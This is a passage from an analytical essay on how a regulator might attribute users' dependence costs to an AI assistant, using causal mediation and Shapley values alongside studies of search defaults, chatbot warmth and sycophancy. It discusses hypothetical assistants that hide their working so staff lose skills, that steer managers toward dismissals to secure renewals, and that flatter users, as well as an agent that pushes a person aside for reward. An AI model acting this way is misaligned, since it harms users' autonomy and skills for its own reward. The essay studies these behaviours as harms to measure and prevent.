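This part of the cost arises only when the skills fade and the clerks also leave. Such an interaction can account for an entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the protein has any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

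The regulator could publish all three figures: 10 from lost skill alone, 30 from the dismissals alone, and 20 from the combination. I think this is the most informative answer, but a cap has to apply to a single number. Suppose the regulator doesn't attribute costs that result from people's free choices to the assistant, and caps the remaining cost at 25. The assistant complies if its part is 10, but not if it is 30.

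The ambiguity disappears if the managers would have dismissed the clerks under either kind of conduct. The total effect is then 100 − 70 = 30, and all of it is direct.

### Averaging over the orders

The two versions correspond to two orders in which the changes could have happened.

| Order | Added by lost skill | Added by the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| **Skills fade first** | 50 − 40 = 10 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
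| **Clerks leave first** | 100 − 70 = 30 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| **Average** | 20 | 40 |

The average is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how a coalition should divide its gains. With n contributors, contributor j receives

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

S is a group of contributors that leaves out j, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the rise in cost when only the members of S have made their changes. The sum covers every such group, and the weights count equally each order in which the contributors could make their changes. The formula works for any number of contributors, including several suppliers of AI systems.

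Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list four properties that a fair division might have:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A contributor who never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Contributors who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A share depends only on what that contributor adds, and doesn't fall when those additions grow.

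The Shapley value is the only division with all four properties, by a theorem from 1985. The developer would choose the order that assigns 10 to lost skill and the insurer would choose the one that assigns 30, but anyone who accepts the four properties has to accept 20.

Accepting them is still a choice. The Shapley value in effect splits the interaction of 20 equally, and nothing about the office requires an equal split. If the hidden working misled the managers about what the dismissals would cost, that is a reason to assign the whole interaction to the assistant, but the formula doesn't account for what anyone knew.

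The result also depends on how the regulator counts contributors. If a dismissal needs signatures from both the finance manager and the personnel manager, there are three contributors, which can be added in six orders. Lost skill adds 30 in the two orders where it comes last and 10 in the other four, so its share is (2 × 30 + 4 × 10) ÷ 6, or about 16.7. The managers' joint share rises from 40 to 43.3 because the paperwork changed. A developer charged only for lost skill could therefore reduce its charge by recommending more signatures.

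### When people and systems respond to each other

So far each party has acted once. Over several years, the managers and the assistant would react to each other, and the office would change in response to both. The number of paths from an early action to a later cost can then grow exponentially, and many of these paths have no clear meaning.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure what passes through a chosen decision-maker instead of a chosen path. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. A different recommendation might help because the treatment is better, or because it prompts the clinician to step in. To isolate the clinician's part, they compare three simulated worlds:

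1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and everyone responds.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation, but the clinician then takes the actions from world 1 while the AI takes those from world 2.

The *agent-specific effect* of the clinician is the difference in outcome between worlds 3 and 2. A path-specific effect can miss this difference if the clinician ignores the recommendations and looks only at the patient. When the analyst holds the AI's treatments fixed, the patient's condition doesn't change, so the clinician has nothing to react to. In world 1 the clinician can react, because they see the patient in the condition the alternative treatment would have produced.

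The paper on decomposition extends Pearl's theorem to this setting:

total effect = effect through all later actions − reverse effect through the state

The last term is the effect that would be lost or gained if the changed action had not altered the state of the world but everybody still acted as if it had. For the claims office, we can treat the choice between actual conduct and plain service as a single action and ask what plain service would have changed. If only the managers' actions change, the cost falls from 100 to 50, an effect of −50. The reverse effect through the state is 50 − 40 = 10, so the total effect is −50 − 10 = −60.

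The two terms add up to the exact total because the formula fixes an order. If the office had actually received plain service, and the regulator had asked what the other conduct would have added, the same formula would have assigned 30 to the managers and 30 to the clerks' skills. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity in the claims office case.

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the theorem to a simulated patient whose treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. They estimate that treatment would have had about a 0.82 probability of success if the clinician had instead given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. About 0.374 of this effect (45.6%) passes through what the AI and the clinician would have done next, and the other 0.446 (54.4%) through the patient's condition.

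They then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the two decision-makers, and attribute the larger share to the AI's later responses. A clinician who has never worked with this AI model may be unable to predict those responses. Excluding them would reduce the clinician's share of the blame from 100% to 73.5%.

Awkwardly, the method can assign none of an effect to a system whose advice contributed to it. In another test, a language model planned the work of two simulated robots. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions, and the robot delivered the object somewhere else. The method assigned all of the effect through later actions to that robot and none to the planner, because the planner could not change the world directly.

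The same applies to staffing advice. Suppose the regulator studies how the insurer's purchase of the assistant raised the enforcement cost, and divides the part due to later actions between the assistant's advice and the managers' dismissal of the clerks. The advice has no effect on the cost if the managers act as they would have without it. The dismissals, once made, have their full effect even if the advice is removed. The advice gets a share of zero whichever of the two is counted first, so this method would never attribute any of the increase to a system that works only by persuading people.

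Sepsis treatment gave a different result because the AI's choice takes effect unless the clinician overrides it. As the simulated clinician became more trusting, their share fell, reaching zero when they accepted everything. Similarly, a staffing budget would count as the assistant's action if it took effect unless a manager objected, but as the manager's action if it needed their signature. I don't think this difference should decide who is responsible when managers approve whatever they receive.

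### An assumption about individual offices

The sepsis figures describe what would have happened to one patient. Data about many patients cannot establish this without further assumptions, so Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity*. In their structural causal model, each variable depends on its known causes and on a noise term that stands for everything else. Noise monotonicity means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that, with the known causes fixed, raising the noise term never lowers the variable's value.

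For the managers, the noise term could be their inclination to cut staff. In the earlier example of 100 offices, 20 would dismiss their reserve clerks without advice and 60 would do so with it. The attributable cost after a dismissal came to 50, just within the budget, but only because the 20 were among the 60. Noise monotonicity implies this overlap if dismissing counts as the higher value, because managers keen enough to dismiss their clerks without advice would also do so with it.

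But some managers may distrust the assistant. Suppose the 20 would dismiss the clerks on their own but keep them if a machine recommended dismissal. The advice then caused all 60 dismissals that followed it, and the attributable cost is 60. A trial would find 20 dismissals per 100 offices without advice and 60 with it in both cases, so whether the assistant complied depends entirely on which case is assumed.

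Noise monotonicity restricts only the counterfactuals, so no observation of such offices can refute it. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice, and suggest computing bounds instead of a single figure. The bounds here are 50 and 60, so the regulator can be sure that the attributable cost reaches the limit, but not that it exceeds it.

### When one variable lies on both routes

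Experiments can sometimes reveal the split in average cost without such assumptions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) defines direct effects by dividing a treatment into components that could, at least in principle, be changed separately. The assistant's conduct has two obvious components, hidden working and advice, so the regulator could assign some offices only the first, some only the second, some both and some neither. If all the offices were like the insurer's, the average cost would be 50 with hidden working alone, 70 with advice alone, 100 with both and 40 with neither, which is enough to calculate the split in both orders.

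This works because the hidden working affects the cost only through skill, and the advice affects it only through the dismissals. Suppose instead that the assistant gives no advice, and the managers dismiss the reserve clerks when they notice that the clerks can no longer settle claims alone. Lost skill now raises the cost directly and also prompts the dismissals. To count only the direct effect, the regulator has to calculate what the cost would be if the clerks' skills had faded but the managers had responded to the skills the clerks would have had under plain service.

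Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a *recanting witness* because it behaves as if the conduct differed between two paths. They prove that no set of experiments can in general identify a path-specific effect that has a recanting witness. Without one, experiments can identify the effect if the background causes of the variables are independent.

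One of their examples concerns the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads patients to take antibiotics, so experiments can't isolate the part of AZT's effect on survival that doesn't come from changes in antibiotic use. In their model, headaches affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers, so experiments can isolate the part that doesn't come from painkiller use.

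Their proof constructs two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about the split. The same construction works for claims offices. Imagine two populations, each containing three equally common types of office:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | Clerks keep their skills either way | Clerks keep their skills only if the assistant shows its working |
| **Type 2** | Clerks keep their skills only if the assistant shows its working | The same as type 1 |
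| **Type 3** | Clerks lose their skills either way | Clerks keep their skills only if the assistant hides its working |

Type 3 in population B is possible because some clerks might learn more by working out a file themselves than by reading an explanation. In both populations, two thirds of offices keep their skills when the assistant shows its working, and one third do when it hides it. Suppose managers dismiss the reserve clerks if and only if skills fade, so an office costs 40 if it keeps its skills and 100 if it doesn't. The average cost is then 60 with the working shown and 80 with it hidden, so the total effect of hiding it is 20.

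To find the direct effect of skill, the regulator combines the skills that clerks have when the working is hidden with the decisions that managers would make if it were shown. In population A the three types then cost 40, 50 and 100. The average is 63.3, so the direct effect is 3.3. In population B they cost 50, 50 and 70. The average is 56.7, so the direct effect is −3.3.

If the regulator varied the assistant's conduct, retrained clerks and ordered dismissals, it would get the same results from both populations, so it still could not tell whether the direct effect of hidden working raised or lowered the average cost.

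Avin and colleagues note that linear models don't have this problem. If skill loss always added 10 to the cost, so that the worst office cost 80 instead of 100, the direct effect would be 3.3 in both populations. In the original example, the interaction that keeps the natural effects from adding up to the total also prevents experiments from identifying the split.

Some researchers change the question to one that experiments can answer. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) examines a popular substitute for natural effects. It replaces the decision that a particular office's managers would make under some conduct with a random draw from the decisions that similar offices would make. Researchers can estimate the substitute effects even when there is a recanting witness. But the direct and indirect parts need not add up to the ordinary total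 effect, and the indirect part can be positive even when no individual has an indirect effect.

For example, suppose half of a group of offices follow advice to dismiss their reserve clerks, at no cost because they have plenty of other staff. In the other half, dismissals would add 30 to each office's cost, but the managers never dismiss anyone. The advice therefore raises no office's cost. If the regulator can't tell the halves apart, the substitute gives every advised office a one-in-two chance of dismissals. That adds 15 in the second half and nothing in the first, so an average increase of 7.5 is attributed to the assistant even though no increase occurred.

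*How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* uses the substitute to divide costs in Korean medical bills, because chronic disease can change how severe an illness is, and severity can affect both pain and spending. The survey did not measure severity. According to the study, the substitute provides a well-defined quantity to estimate but does not adjust for severity. A regulator might accept this limitation for a national average, but not for deciding whether one developer broke a rule.

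### Removing the incentive instead of measuring the effect

Path-specific effects can also help a developer design a system's training. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its goals, such as a person's political beliefs. They call such a part a *delicate state* if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A *path-specific objective* rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate state.

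An assistant rewarded for contract renewals has an incentive to recommend that insurers dismiss their reserve clerks, because insurers without clerks are unlikely to cancel. With a path-specific objective, the developer calculates the reward using the staffing decisions managers would have made if the assistant had behaved in some default way. Persuading managers to dismiss clerks therefore does not increase the assistant's reward.

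Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. This agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate state, and in the claims office it could adapt its service after the managers cut staff on their own initiative.

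The developer still has to specify how the delicate state would have evolved by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value. They also point out that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects of an agent that acts over several steps. The three options resemble the baselines for attributable cost, but a poor estimate does less damage here, because any default that does not depend on the agent's action still removes the incentive to influence the delicate state, even if it predicts that state badly.

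An agent with no incentive to change the delicate state may still change it as a side effect of pursuing something else, so the method is safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but withstands random fumbling. They consider stability hard to prove, although a single counterexample can disprove it.

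One experiment simulated a recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations cause more, because they show users the same topics more often.

Clerks' skills are not stable either, since they fade when somebody else does the work. The assistant may hide its working only because explanations take time to write, and have no incentive to make the clerks less capable. A path-specific objective that protects both the clerks' skills and the managers' staffing decisions would then not stop the assistant from hiding its working, and the enforcement cost would still rise to 50. If the managers respond to the fading skills by dismissing the reserve clerks, the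 cost would reach 100, although the assistant had nothing to gain from either change.

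## How habits, skills and beliefs make one user or firm dependent

Every method of attribution described so far needs equations for how people respond to an assistant. Writing them requires estimating how fast clerks lose their skills when the assistant doesn't show how it reached its answers, and finding out whether managers keep it because it is good, already installed, or something the office can no longer manage without. Economists and psychologists have measured some of these responses, but their results support a causal claim only where the researchers, rather than the users, decided who received which treatment.

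### Past use and lasting differences

In a hypothetical market, 200 insurers can take up or drop an AI assistant every month. In January, 100 of them use it. In February, 82 of those 100 use it again, but 18 of the other 100 do. Using the assistant in January seems to raise the chance of using it in February by 64 percentage points.

This may be *state dependence*, in which past use causes present use, for instance because staff get used to the assistant or forget how to work without it. All 200 insurers could be alike, with each more likely to use the assistant simply because it did so the month before.

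Lasting differences between insurers would produce the same figures. Suppose 100 insurers are keen and use the assistant in any month with a probability of 90%, whatever they did earlier. The other 100 are reluctant and use it with a probability of 10%. On average, the numbers come out like this:

| | Keen | Reluctant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used it in January** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Of these, used it in February** | 81 | 1 | 82 |
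| **Did not use it in January** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Of these, used it in February** | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Using the assistant in January has no effect here. It only reveals which insurers are likely to be keen.

A regulator could tell the two explanations apart by randomly choosing which insurers have the assistant in January. With state dependence, 82% of the insurers that had it and 18% of the others would use it in February. With lasting differences, 50% of each group would. Records through March would also help. Of the 18 insurers that started in February, 82% would continue in March with state dependence, but only 50% with lasting differences, because half of the 18 are reluctant. The March comparison assumes that attitudes stay fixed and that only the previous month matters. An insurer that changed its mind during the year could look like one that had become dependent.

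State dependence does not by itself make the assistant responsible. The staff would also have got used to an assistant that provided plain service if it had been in the office in January. With plain service as the reference policy, only the extra dependence caused by the actual assistant's conduct is attributed to it.

### Seven channels

One user or firm can come to rely on an AI system in at least seven ways. Each involves both the system's actions and human adoption choices, so to separate their effects, the regulator needs to observe a case where only one factor changes.

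| Channel | What the system or its supplier does | What the person does | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Provides good service | Tries it and thinks better of it | Pay people to try it, then ask them to choose again |
| **Inattention** | Comes preset, or renews automatically | Never reconsiders | Make some people choose, and leave others on the default |
| **Switching costs** | Makes leaving slow, for example by hiding an export option | Decides that leaving isn't worth the trouble | Do the switching for them |
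| **Habit** | Offers the same routine every day | Comes to prefer what is familiar | Remove it until the familiarity fades, then offer it again |
| **Loss of skill** | Does the work without explaining it | Stops practising | Vary the explanations, then test people without the system |
| **Attachment** | Imitates a friend | Confides in it | Assign warmer and colder versions at random |
| **Reorganised work** | Supports new workflows | Dismisses staff and rebuilds processes | Swap in an equally good rival and see what stops working |

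Suspending an AI assistant as an enforcement measure can harm equally heavy users to very different degrees. Someone who keeps the assistant out of inattention may lose nothing, and may gain if a rival suits them better. Someone who keeps it because it is good loses a week of good service, as they would if a plain service were suspended. Habit makes the first days of a suspension unpleasant and then wears off. People who have lost skills or reorganised their work around the assistant are harmed even if they dislike it, because they have no other way to get the work done in time.

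### Separating the channels in web search

Google has about 90% of the global web search market. US antitrust authorities blame this partly on contracts that make Google the default in browsers, whereas Google credits the quality of its product. This dispute resembles the one between the regulator and the developer of the claims assistant, and economists have tested the two explanations on real users.

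Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers in March and April 2024. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's criteria and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the economists divided these Google users at random into four groups:

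- The *control* group only learned how to change the browser's bookmarks.
- The *active-choice* group had to say which search engine they wanted as the default, and received help in setting it.
- The *paid-trial* group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for two weeks. They then had to make an active choice.
- The *changed-default* group could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change it back.

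The next table gives Bing's share of searches, averaged over everyone in a group, including people who refused the money.

| Group | During the paid period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | – | 1% |
| **Active choice** | – | 2.5% |
| **Paid trial** | 60% | 22% |
| **Changed default** | 73% | 40% |

Making people choose a search engine removes inattention and switching costs, but it hardly increased the use of Bing. People in the paid trial faced the same choice after using Bing for two weeks, and many more of them picked it. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The group whose default was changed to Bing never had to choose again, so some of them kept it without wanting it. Of those who kept Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said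 they preferred it.

The gap of 18 points between the last two groups probably overstates inattention. For $10, 81% of people agreed to change their default for two days, but 58% switched to Bing for two weeks, so the changed-default group started with more people on Bing. Among those who took the money, Bing's final share was 46% with the changed default and 35% after the paid trial. This comparison is also imperfect, because people who accept a two-day offer may differ from those who accept a two-week one.

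The 65 people who started out with Bing behaved differently. When they had to choose, 14% picked Google at once, and being paid to use Google for two weeks made no measurable difference. They seem to have known Google already and to have stayed with Bing through inertia. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that users can stay with the same kind of product for different reasons.

### What the search model estimates

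Allcott and colleagues combine these comparisons in a model of how people choose. Before the experiment, the share of users who have left the default for the alternative is

(1 − φ) · S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the share of users who never reconsider the default. Δ is how much better people believe the alternative is than the default, and is negative if they think it is worse. σ is the one-off cost of switching, and the factor 1 − δ spreads it over later periods, where δ is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one. The function S turns the result into the share of attentive users who would choose the alternative.

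The estimated φ is 34%, and the estimated switching cost is less than a cent per two-week period. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, but only $2.99 after two weeks of experience with it. This 21-cent drop changes which search engine many people choose, because many users are nearly indifferent between Google and Bing.

The economists used these figures to simulate markets that nobody has observed. The last column gives the change, in dollars, in what an average user gains from search.

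| Simulated market | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| **As it was** | 88.9% | – |
| **Everyone attentive, no switching costs** | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| **Everyone knows the true quality** | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| **Both changes together** | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| **Choice screen in Chrome** | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| **Bing as the default everywhere** | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| **Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome** | 74.1% | $0.06 |

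Correcting people's beliefs lowers Google's share by 9.2 points, and removing inertia raises it by 0.2. Making both changes lowers it by 13.1 points. The separate effects add up to a drop of only 9.0, and the other 4.1 points are an interaction, like the missing 20 in the claims office. Mistaken beliefs therefore account for 9.2 points if the analyst corrects them before removing inertia and 13.3 if the analyst corrects them afterward. The Shapley value, which averages the two, is about 11.3. Allcott and colleagues explain that most users' choices are overdetermined. Google is their default, and they would have chosen it anyway because of what they believe about its quality.

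An active-choice test alone would therefore mislead a regulator. It would suggest that Google dominates because people want it. They do, but partly because they have never tried Bing, and the default is one reason they haven't. Asking the managers in the claims office whether they want to keep the assistant has the same weakness, unless they have recently spent a few weeks using something else.

In the model, a product can also dominate a market even though most of its users would lose little without it. If two weeks without Google costs the median user $3.20, a one-week suspension would cost about $1.60, provided that Bing remained available. Some users would lose far more, since about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even when the payment was $25. Most of the loss from a suspension would thus fall on a minority of users, as seems to have happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

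The economists did not establish whether people who kept using Bing after the trial had learned that it was good or had formed a habit. When they replaced learning with habit in their model, the predicted market shares barely changed, so a competition authority can ignore the difference. But it matters to a regulator of dependence, because if access were suspended, someone who had stayed out of habit would lose less and less over time, while someone who correctly judged the product to be better would keep losing.

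The experiment also tested how strongly people respond to worse service. For half of the people offered $10, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page without telling them. They noticed, and rated Bing lower than the others did. But Bing's share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. A product can evidently get worse without losing many users, so continued use is weak evidence that people would approve of how a system treats them.

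The participants were paid survey-takers who were younger and better educated than American adults in general. The results may not hold on phones. AI assistants also do things that search engines don't, such as settling claims and acting as confidants.

### Trials that varied how the AI behaved

To measure attachment, researchers have to vary how a chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They added a *steering vector*, a pattern that strengthens or weakens one trait, to the language model's internal activity. The trait was *relationship-seeking*, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user.

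In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics. The table gives the effects in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm instead of cold versions | Personal instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling understood** | +10.3 | +3.5 |
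| **Reliance** | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| **Willingness to disclose** | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| **Intention to seek AI companionship in future** | +5.8 | +7.5 |

This design varied the user's part as well as the AI's, because users usually pick the topic outside a trial. The AI's warmth did more than personal topics to make people feel understood, but personal topics did more to increase reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, following its advice or using its information. How much of the dependence a regulator attributed to the AI would therefore vary with the outcome it measured.

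The appeal of the warm versions faded. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Four weeks with the warm versions brought no measurable improvement in participants' emotional or social health.

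Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of the participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Warm conduct and personal topics each produced one extra case for every 23 people (about 4.3%), and the two together produced one for every 11 (about 9.1%). The combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, so there is little interaction to dispute, unlike with the loss of 100 in the claims office.

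The warm versions' effects are measured against cold versions, so a different reference policy would give different figures. On a warmth scale where the warmest version scores 1, attachment peaked at about 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. A developer whose product scored 0.5 could argue that it was only slightly warmer than its competitors. Measured against them, its attributable effect would probably be small, although its users would be just as attached.

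A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. At the end of each study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little extra time. In the four-week trial 44% of participants did so, about twice the odds in the single-conversation study. This looks like state dependence, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between the groups could also contribute.

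Flattery also seems to make people more likely to return to an AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read an AI's reply to somebody else's dispute. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people who got the sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using the AI for similar questions 13% higher, a difference of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more.

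These are intentions after a single session, and the comparison may exaggerate the effect of flattery. In the live experiment, the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People might well avoid returning to that chatbot even if flattery did not attract them to the first one.

The differences are smaller when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People were still more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with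 the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social contact, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but they spent about as much time with other people as before.

Ibrahim and colleagues then let 500 other people try all three styles without labels and pick the one they wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best. If a developer offers a choice of styles, the conduct that increases reliance becomes something the user requested. The choice is free but poorly informed, since users can't learn from a short conversation what three weeks of flattery will do. The friends and relatives it affects also have no say in it.

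### Usage that people chose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They found no significant effect of any condition on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

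The trial can't show whether heavy use made participants lonelier or more dependent, because they decided for themselves how much to chat, as the 200 insurers decided whether to use their assistant. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, just as keen insurers use an assistant more. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, or at least encourage randomly chosen participants to chat more.

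The lack of significant effects is also weak evidence that conduct doesn't matter. The trial divided participants among nine combinations of three modes and three kinds of conversation, with about 109 people in each, so it could easily have missed small effects. Kirk and colleagues had twice as many participants and manipulated warmth more directly. Neither trial found that the AI's assigned conduct affected loneliness.

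Records from ordinary use cover far more people, but researchers have even less control over who uses a chatbot and how. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion to the OpenAI and MIT trial, adds an automated analysis of over 4 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Such data can show how often people discuss their feelings with a chatbot, but not how they would have fared without one.

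In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and for conditions that make this more likely, including reliance. Their reliance scale is close to the idea of an enforcement cost. It runs from users who function normally without the AI to users who cannot get through the day without it.

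Severe cases of any one problem were rare. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common kind of severe distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Counting moderate cases as well, the overall risk ranged from about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle to under 1% of those on software development. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, people often worried about message limits or dismissed other sources of help.

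In many of these conversations, the user and the AI both contributed. Users asked what to do or what to write, the AI supplied a complete script, and users appear to have sent it unchanged. When the subject was a moral judgement, nearly all of them sought a verdict. Users also rated conversations with more potential for distortion higher than average. These findings don't show what the same users would have done if the AI had asked them what they wanted to say instead of writing it for them.

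The share of moderate and severe cases in user feedback rose over the year to late 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because different people may have started giving feedback or users may have come to trust AI more. If so, the trend would partly reflect who was using the system and how, as in the example of the keen and reluctant insurers.

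They also argue that losing a skill need not disempower anybody. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want with satellite navigation. But the lost skill does matter for the enforcement cost, because the sailor needs it when the satellite signal stops.

Even asking people directly gives uncertain results. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares young adults' own reports of dependence on AI chatbots with existing measures of dependence and finds a mismatch. The groups in the study differed significantly in how often they used chatbots, but not in how long their sessions lasted. Legislation on companion chatbots focuses on long sessions as a sign of problematic use, but a regulator who measured only session length would miss people who consult a chatbot briefly before every small decision.

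### Skills and reorganised work

For the claims office, the most important channels are the loss of skill and the reorganisation of work, and ordinary usage data reveal little about either. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use contain tasks and outputs, but not whether the user could now do the task alone. Controlled studies measure this more directly, but in narrower groups, and their results vary greatly with how the AI helps. Fan claims only that existing measurements cannot determine whether AI has eroded skill formation across the population.

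As a remedy, Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to independent tests of skill. Researchers would vary whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. A regulator could do this in claims offices by having the assistant hand over finished files in some, show its working in others, and comment on a clerk's first attempt in the rest. After six months, all the clerks would settle the same set of files with the assistant switched off. Because the regulator assigned how the assistant behaved in each office, any average difference beyond chance would be due to that behavior. If clerks could instead choose whether to read the explanations, the most conscientious would probably read them and do better on the test for other reasons too.

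Testing whether clerks have forgotten skills would miss the clerks who joined after the assistant arrived and had no skill to lose. Fan distinguishes expertise people already have from expertise they have yet to form. Suppose that a fifth of the clerks leave each year and their replacements never learn to settle a claim alone. After five years, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the staff could do so, even if the older clerks had forgotten nothing. The same could happen to doctors who train with a diagnostic system from their first day. A regulator has to compare what newcomers can do with what they would have learned under plain service, because their own earlier performance can't serve as a baseline.

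Reorganisation is harder to study by random assignment, because few firms would let a researcher decide whom they dismiss. They might agree to vary the timing, so that some departments rebuild their processes around the assistant at once while others keep the old process running beside it for a year. Suspending the assistant for a week in both groups would then measure how much of the loss comes from the rebuilding. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, most of the work lay outside the model, which suggests that the share could be large, but this is a single case.

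### Users with several chatbots

In web search, the main barrier to switching was that people had never tried the alternative, but keen users of AI chatbots have usually tried several. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online communities interested in technology. Of the 170 who gave complete answers on this point, 82.4% had used two or more chatbots in the previous six months and 52.9% had used three or more. Awan, Munaf and Noor conclude that switching costs are negligible. That conclusion may not apply to the wider public, since about 80% of the respondents used AI daily.

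People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues see this as a sign of habit and default effects. The gap could also arise because people who started elsewhere want different things from a chatbot, or because some who started with ChatGPT and disliked it left before the survey.

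The survey is relevant to dependence on one AI system, but not to dependence on AI in general. Having spare chatbots, like the Pentagon having extra suppliers, doesn't help if they all have to be suspended at once.

Access to a second chatbot may not protect people who are attached to the first. Users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, even though they had its successor in the same app.

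## How dependence spreads through prices, competitors and lost alternatives

An insurer that never buys an AI assistant can still lose money when a regulator suspends one. Suppose it settles every claim by hand in a town where most of its rivals use the assistant. During a suspension, those rivals need experienced clerks and offer them high wages. The insurer has to match those offers or lose its staff, so it bears an enforcement cost that comes from other firms' decisions to adopt the assistant.

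### What one insurer's adoption does to the others

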